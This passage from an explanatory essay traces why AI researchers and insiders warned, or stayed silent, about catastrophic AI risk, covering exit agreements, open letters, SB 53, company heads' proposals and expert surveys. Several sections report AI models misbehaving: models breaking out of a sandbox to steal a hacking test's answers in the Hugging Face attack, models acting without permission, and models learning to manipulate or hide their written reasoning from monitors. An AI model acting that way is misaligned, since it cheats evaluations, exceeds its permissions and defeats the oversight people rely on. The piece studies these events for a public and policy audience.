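LeCun's own forecasts also suggest that he and Bengio disagree mainly about whether companies can contain what they build, the other difference Bengio named, rather than about dates. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun thought human-level AI possible within 5 to 10 years through new designs, within the 5 to 20 years that alarmed Bengio in 2023. He was no more worried than before, because he expected the new designs to have guardrails built in. In February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he expected machines to surpass human intelligence gradually,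 over decades. Dates matter most to his argument here, because gradual progress would leave more time to correct mistakes.

Bengio and LeCun each have reasons to find their own conclusions attractive, though that doesn't show who is right. Bengio worried that executives such as LeCun, then at Meta, might play down the risk. LeCun's new company will benefit if investors lose faith in language models, and Bengio's organisation receives money from funders who are concerned about existential risk.

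### Declining to warn

A researcher who thinks extinction by AI is practically impossible would be dishonest to sign a statement saying that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Others may take the danger seriously but reject the proposed remedy, as Hinton perhaps did with the pause. Some also think that warnings do harm. LeCun told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "incredibly destructive" and had terrified the public, while Gebru and her colleagues feared that such talk would help the companies escape responsibility. People with these views can sincerely decline to warn, even if they are wrong. They may also be deceiving themselves, as Bengio says he did.

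Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that more than 1,300 people signed a letter in July 2023 calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Like LeCun's interviews and Ng's estimate, the letter gave the public an opposing view to weigh against the warnings. Bove (2023) reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens* that Bengio considered such disagreement normal in science but thought it should make companies pause and reflect.

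The public learns much less from researchers who stay silent than from those who argue their views openly. Readers of the pause letter in March could not tell that Hinton, who had not signed it, was already alarmed, or that LeCun, whose name was on it, disagreed. LeCun's public arguments have since let anyone compare his expectations about sandboxes and language models with what happened.

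## 2024 to 2026: employees and company heads warn about what they are building

Hinton said Google never told him to keep quiet about AI, and he attributed his silence to loyalty. People who left OpenAI had a financial reason to stay quiet, because until May 2024 they risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested, or became the employee's to keep, over several years. When employees left, the company asked them to sign a general release containing a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. The agreement had no end date, and signers could not reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

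The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published these terms on 17 May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, had resigned that week, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He had refused to sign the terms, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

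Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could pressure departing employees, because they had no way of knowing that the company wouldn't.

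On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, except where the clause also bound the company. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own exit agreements had contained such clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

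Nobody knows how many warnings OpenAI's agreements prevented. Some of the people who signed may have had no complaints. But because they could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because their contract forbade criticism.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

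- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They should give employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They should let employees raise concerns openly with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
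- They should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen signed the letter anonymously. They were two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories who still worked there. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. A company could train a model that its own staff thought dangerous without breaking any law. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. An employee who disclosed confidential details of a dangerous ability might also help someone misuse it. OpenAI answered that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

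California has since turned part of the letter into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models may not use a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not punish them for reporting it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and keep the person who used it informed.

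SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It mainly gives them a right to warn officials and their own managers. It doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press, although the signers of the 2024 letter wanted a right to warn the public.

### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed it, as did public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

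The institute's 2023 pause letter had asked for a six-month stop to work on the next generation of models. The new statement had no time limit, but it would have let companies go on building anything short of superintelligence. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the new statement, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to put into practice, mainly because nobody can be sure beforehand whether a new model will be superintelligent. The ban would therefore have to apply to some weaker system or to the computing power used for training. The signers did not say where to set the threshold.

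### Warnings after the Hugging Face attack

A few months later Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned with a letter about a world "in peril". In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore described the letter as full of poetry and "painfully devoid of specifics". Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, and other employees could then cite a specific event. OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

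On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Their employers were now trying to automate AI research.

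On the day the statement appeared, just under a quarter of its signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous. In 2024, nearly half the signers of the much smaller "Right to Warn" letter had withheld their names. The new signers were asking for much less, and they had less to fear from their employers because Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed too.

### Pachocki's essay

OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce those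 bars. He also wanted governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

Pachocki's reasons were technical. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. Its developers reward a model for good results but try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any of it down.

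Pachocki nevertheless gave reasons to keep building. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend themselves against other AI. Models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thought there was little time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. He added that progress on safety had usually come from general progress in AI. OpenAI would keep working towards recursive self-improvement because he believed that was the only way to stay at the frontier, though he did not think greatly speeding up research was right for the field as a whole.

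According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, nine days before the essay, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Pachocki's phrase "for much longer" is consistent with training one more model, but it doesn't specify how long that is.

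Pachocki also wrote in the essay that in mid-2023 he and a colleague saw the first results showing that they could scale up models that reason. They spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime, and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". Like Hinton with PaLM, they had evidence that outsiders lacked. OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year later, in September 2024.

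### Coxon's resignation

Two days after Pachocki's essay, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a seven-post thread on X, Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

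He thought that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to be first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He asked other researchers whether they should quietly carry on working because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

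Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". One former employee's report of private conversations is limited evidence, and several of these executives had said in 2023 that AI might cause extinction. But two of his former colleagues supported parts of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

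Coxon told Time why others stayed (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening. They conclude that the best they can do is make their own work as safe as possible, even if they see a decent chance that everything spirals out of control. These people accept the argument that AI is dangerous, and may not even be hiding it, but they no longer believe that anything they do could affect the outcome.

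Coxon had less to gain from his warning than most insiders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI while accusing it of irresponsibility, which Kokotajlo in 2024 had expected to be impossible. But four months is a short time to judge a company, and Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared it would have to cut corners later if the race went on.

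SB 53 probably would not have protected this warning. Coxon trained models and did not assess their risks, he addressed the public rather than an official, and he worried more about where the whole industry was heading than about a particular danger at Anthropic.

Within days the thread had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to a software developer's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed some of this to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, whereas Hinton had resigned when the public was mostly astonished by AI. Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," which was unusual for the head of a company that an employee had just denounced.

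### Amodei's plan

Amodei explained what he agreed with on 12 September. AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said this did not mean halting training. Companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
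2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting outsiders see how fast it is going, which does not slow it down. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products needs help from governments, because it may break competition law. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for such an agreement.

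Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because he thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

He still thought the 2023 proposals to pause had made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. In his view, studying the models of that period to learn how to align powerful agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he expected that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

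This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter asked for more than research. Its signers also wanted shared safety rules, independent audits and capable regulators. Work on those didn't require a dangerous model, and 2023 would have been a good time to start it. Amodei himself had signed a statement in July saying that the world still lacked the tools to slow down together.

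Hinton backed Amodei in an interview on Australian radio, reported on 14 September. He called the warning sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to keep control of them. Taken literally, that is a stronger demand than Amodei's, because companies would have to stop at that point however carefully they paced themselves. Hinton also said experts were guessing at the odds, which he put well above 1 per cent and well below 99.

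### The Security Council and the scientists' letter

On 23 September Bengio, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. Bengio published his full text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (IT之家, 2026) summarised Altman's speech, and *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported Amodei's requests.

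| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Developers must prove a system's safety to independent experts before training it and again before releasing it; they must have licences and liability insurance, and report all security incidents |
| Altman | International standards for testing abilities, assessing risks, safeguards and human oversight; no training of a model without a very strong case that people can control it |
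| Amodei | Agreement not to let AI build biological weapons; ways to verify what models can do; common standards for testing and for loss of control and misuse |

Bengio and Altman both wanted developers to make the case for safety before training, but they differed on who should judge it. Bengio told the council to trust independent experts and not to count on the companies. He said the companies had promised to slow down if they could, and that they were able to do so.

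Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman considers no level of catastrophic risk acceptable, not even 0.1 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the standard is not absurd. But Hubinger's estimate was at least a hundred times higher than 0.1 per cent. His figure covers every company's AI over a decade, so it can't be compared directly with the risk of one model. Still, no company has shown how it would demonstrate a risk as low as Altman's standard requires.

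Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, supported the speakers and said the company heads were telling governments "it cannot be left to them". The United States rejected their request. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure.

A letter published on 13 October had a much narrower aim. More than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems and to keep a record of failures. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported that they wanted developers to tell this body about every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body to eventually make each one public. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction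 could still support this. LeCun himself had blamed leaky sandboxes for the Hugging Face attack, which is a good reason to have such a body.

### Bengio's appeal to employees

In his open letter of 8 October, Bengio told employees who truly put safety first that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He did not condemn those who stayed, and he acknowledged that they had far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

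Bengio answered the fatalism Coxon had described by quoting a line from Altman's speech, "We have a choice in front of us." He wrote that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had often spoken about the risk but were not acting as if they believed they had a choice. He also rejected the claim that the United States had to reach recursive self-improvement before China, or one American company before another. He thought neither country and none of the companies was ready to build such systems safely.

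Bengio told the employees that his nonprofit, LawZero, needed people like them. It had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that does not scheme and that follows human safety instructions. He therefore had an interest in their leaving their companies, though a very different one from a shareholder's. If LawZero succeeds, the people who join it will have left the race and helped build safer AI. But its method is unproven, and the frontier companies will keep building in the meantime with the employees who stay.

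### The case for staying

People who warn about AI while building it usually say that they can't stop it alone. Marks wrote that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Three companies are equally likely to be the first to build superintelligence. If one slows down, it halves the chance that its own system would cause a catastrophe, but its chance of being first falls from one in three to one in ten, and its rivals' combined chance rises to nine in ten.

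| | Every company has a 10% risk | The slower company has an 8% risk, its rivals 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10% | 10.7% |
| One company slows down | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| All three slow down | 5% | 5.3% |

In both cases, an agreement is far better than slowing down alone, which supports the companies' requests for help from governments. But slowing down alone increases the total risk only if the company is more careful than its rivals. Coxon and Bengio both describe companies that believe they are more careful than their rivals, which can't be true of all of them. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

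The example also assumes that nobody copies the company that slows down, but Amodei's own strategy depends on companies copying one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called this a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a responsible practice, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

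Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the clearest recent test of this approach. In October the company gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Amodei noted that the White House had since urged the industry to take similar steps. A company outside the race would probably not have had this influence, but it concerns inspection, and the steps that would limit the speed of progress still depend on other people.

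Employees have influence too. More than a thousand of them signed the July statement, and Amodei's essay took up its title. Coxon resigned four days before the essay, which may have hastened it, although Amodei gave other reasons. Insiders can time a resignation to attract attention, but they can do this only once. They also give up their influence inside the company, and their employer may replace them with someone less worried.

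### The case against

Critics reply that when companies warn of the dangers but do not hold back, their warnings make the race look responsible. Dave Karpf, a scholar who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the dangers worse. But Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should police itself. Altman and Musk had welcomed Amodei's plan.

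The companies' lobbying is better evidence for the critics than the companies' motives are. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki had just called for safety bars that outside auditors could enforce. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. He conceded that the lack of one was "the big issue" and said that other companies lacked one too. His response addresses a complaint about reporting but doesn't explain why OpenAI would oppose the audits.

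Anthropic has faced the opposite accusation, that it wants regulation in order to hurt its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had replied that the company tries very hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Others thought his proposals too weak for his own forecasts. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected to his plan to start with transparency and add stricter rules once there was evidence for them. California passed SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, but Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. By November he was proposing federal legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

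The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023. On 18 November 2026 it issued a new statement calling his company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster. They agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words, but not necessarily on what it should do instead. The organisers pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

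In his November essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's record, writing that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission and that its existence should make the whole industry safer. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits would be great. He wrote that he believed people could build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Two months earlier, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said that the company did not yet have a plan for building superintelligence safely. Coxon has left and Bengio is urging others to do the same, while Amodei is going ahead on the assumption that Anthropic can find a plan in time.

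## Why researchers stayed quiet: surveys and competing explanations

Hinton, Bengio and the employees who resigned have all explained why they spoke when they did, but most AI researchers have never said anything in public about extinction. The best evidence of what they believed comes from anonymous surveys. As early as 2016, the typical respondent thought that if machines ever surpassed people at everything, there was a one in twenty chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

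### One chance in twenty

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run three of these surveys with colleagues. The first took place in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, which was extended in October 2023 to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals.

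Each time, they asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than the usual meaning of human-level AI. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

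| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Year with a 10% chance of such machines | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of such machines | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

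All three surveys show what researchers thought before ChatGPT and in the year after it, not what they think in late 2026. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, found a median forecast of even odds that a less capable kind of machine would exist by 2040 to 2050.

A median of 5 per cent means that at least half the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. Answers varied widely. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents, or about 1,000 people, put it at 10 per cent or more. Only about 350 people had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction when it came out that May. Even if all of them had taken the survey and answered 10 per cent or more, about 650 other respondents who gave that answer had not signed.

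These people were not necessarily hiding anything. The surveys did not ask respondents whether they had spoken publicly, and some had. Bengio and Selman let Grace and colleagues thank them by name in 2023. Many of the others may never have been invited to sign. A high estimate also did not always go with pessimism. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make respondents most hopeful for humanity, 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 38 per cent a faster one and the rest the current one. A researcher with such views could decline to join a call for a pause without concealing anything.

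In 2016, AAAI assured the White House that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. That may well have been true even of researchers who, as in that year's figures, put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty, just as Fermi could call a ten per cent chance remote. But a government official who read "sceptical" would have been unlikely to guess that they put the chance that high.

### How much the number means

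Most of the people Grace and her colleagues contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. To reduce this problem, the researchers did not mention risk in the invitations. In 2016 they also compared their respondents with 399 people who had not answered, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. This rules out some kinds of bias, but the two groups could still have held different opinions about extinction.

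The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they should have been close, since occupations are made up of tasks.

In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts suggested that the gap was due either to chance or to a known bias that makes more specific stories seem more probable. The same gap appeared in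 2023 with several times as many respondents, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Grace and colleagues also cite a forecasting study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but it would be rash to treat 5 per cent as an estimate that each of them already held before the survey. The surveys do show that most respondents, when asked, would not rule out catastrophe.

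### Arguments they had not met

Some researchers may also have stayed quiet because they had never thought about the subject. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and presented them with the standard arguments about risk. Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 of them came from a random sample of people who had submitted papers to the same two conferences that Grace used. Few of those invited agreed to talk, so those who did were probably more curious and friendly than most. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, so many of them had probably not considered the arguments closely before.

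In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 people how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". He also asked how much they agreed with nine statements based on objections he had found in 42 of Gates's interviews.

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
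|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a specialised one) | 41% |
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

LeCun and Russell debated instrumental convergence in public in 2019. Only 21 per cent of Field's respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

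The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The sample also included up to ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for the study. They knew the terms and worried about the risks, so they may have produced much of the correlation. Worry can also lead people to read about a subject, rather than the other way round. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is most of what instrumental convergence means.

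Field also had respondents answer again after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: Russell's summary of the problem, Joy's essay, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. Their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's summary should have changed its readers' opinions. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

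The survey has other weaknesses. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and respondents needed only a year of relevant work to count as experts. The survey is useful as a rough guide to which opinions tend to go together, but it is too small to establish what causes them.

### Five explanations

The silence of researchers who knew the arguments needs another explanation. Surveys could in principle test each of the usual ones.

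| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The danger seemed remote | Researchers think the problem is real but not urgent, and speak when their forecasts shorten |
| Motivated reasoning | Those with the most to lose from the bad news believe it least, even in private |
| Loyalty to an employer, or fear of one | Company researchers worry as much as academics in private but say less in public |
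| Fear of ridicule or of lost funding | Academics keep quiet too, until respected colleagues speak |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their worry |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Hinton gave both his forecast and his loyalty to Google as reasons for staying quiet, and Bengio gave both his forecast and motivated reasoning.

### Distance

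The surveys support the first explanation best. In 2022 AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's argument that a capable machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 27 per cent thought working on it then was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 40 per cent thought it was less valuable. In Field's later survey, 42 per cent agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

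The timing also fits this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave even odds that such machines would exist moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the months in which Hinton and Bengio shortened their own forecasts. Meanwhile, the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the mean fell. That question told respondents to assume that the machines would exist, so a change in expected dates need not have changed their answers. Like Hinton, researchers as a group seem to have changed their minds much more about when such machines would come than about how dangerous they would be.

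Distance can't fully explain why researchers stayed quiet, though. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while forecasts hardly changed. The danger was also remote only in Fermi's sense. The respondents of 2016 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, but they also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025, which was then nine years away. Multiplying that by the 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome gives about one in 200, which Rabi would not have called remote. This estimate is crude because it combines two different kinds of average.

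It is also unclear how much the forecasts were based on technical evidence. In 2016, respondents who had gone to university in Asia expected the machines in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and could read the same papers. By 2023, the gap between Asia and the rest of the world was 11 years. Local opinion, or different readings of the question, must have strongly influenced the dates researchers considered realistic.

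### Motive

Motivated reasoning could have been one of those influences. If concern for careers and reputations biased researchers' judgement, we might expect the most senior and most cited to predict the latest arrival of advanced AI, because they had the most invested in the field. Grace and her colleagues found no such pattern in 2016 or 2023. Industry researchers also did not give lower odds of disaster than academics. In 2023 the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both groups, although industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes.

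These results count against the simple idea that a big salary keeps people from seeing danger. They provide little evidence for or against the kind of motivated reasoning Bengio describes, which came from love of the work and would affect a doctoral student as much as a professor. Everyone in these surveys had published research on AI. A fair test would also need people who understood the technology equally well but had nothing at stake in it, and they are hard to find.

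Field's results show why the question is difficult. On a five-point scale, respondents who wanted very capable AI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn our AIs off if they behave badly, while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8. The enthusiasts may have believed in the off switch because they wanted the machines, but honest reasoning would produce the same correlation, because anyone who sincerely believes a machine can be reliably turned off has less reason to delay building it.

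### Employers, ridicule and money

The equal medians for industry and academia fit the third explanation better, since it requires company researchers to have worried privately. There is plenty of evidence that employers discouraged some of them from speaking, including the papers Google blocked and OpenAI's exit agreements. But 82 per cent of the respondents in 2016 worked in academia. Most of them had no technology company to be loyal to and no shares to lose, although some may have hoped for a company job or grant.

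Academics instead had to fear their colleagues' opinions, as Bostrom and Conitzer had both observed. The 2023 survey suggests that this fear had some basis even after Hinton's warning. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who voiced such a concern could therefore expect many colleagues to attribute it to a misunderstanding, which is especially embarrassing for an expert.

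The evidence on money comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a May and June 2022 survey of 327 people who work on language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT. Thirty per cent expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62 per cent expected this within thirty. So researchers still had the AI winters in mind just before the largest boom in the field's history.

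But researchers who expected a collapse did not necessarily keep quiet to prevent one. Some respondents thought the field would shrink because it would merge with the rest of AI, and others may have expected a few rich companies to take it over. Warnings might not have cost the field money anyway, since the 2015 open letter had brought money in. Fear of another winter is a good explanation for researchers' distrust of bold claims in 2009 or 2015, but a weaker one for their silence by 2022.

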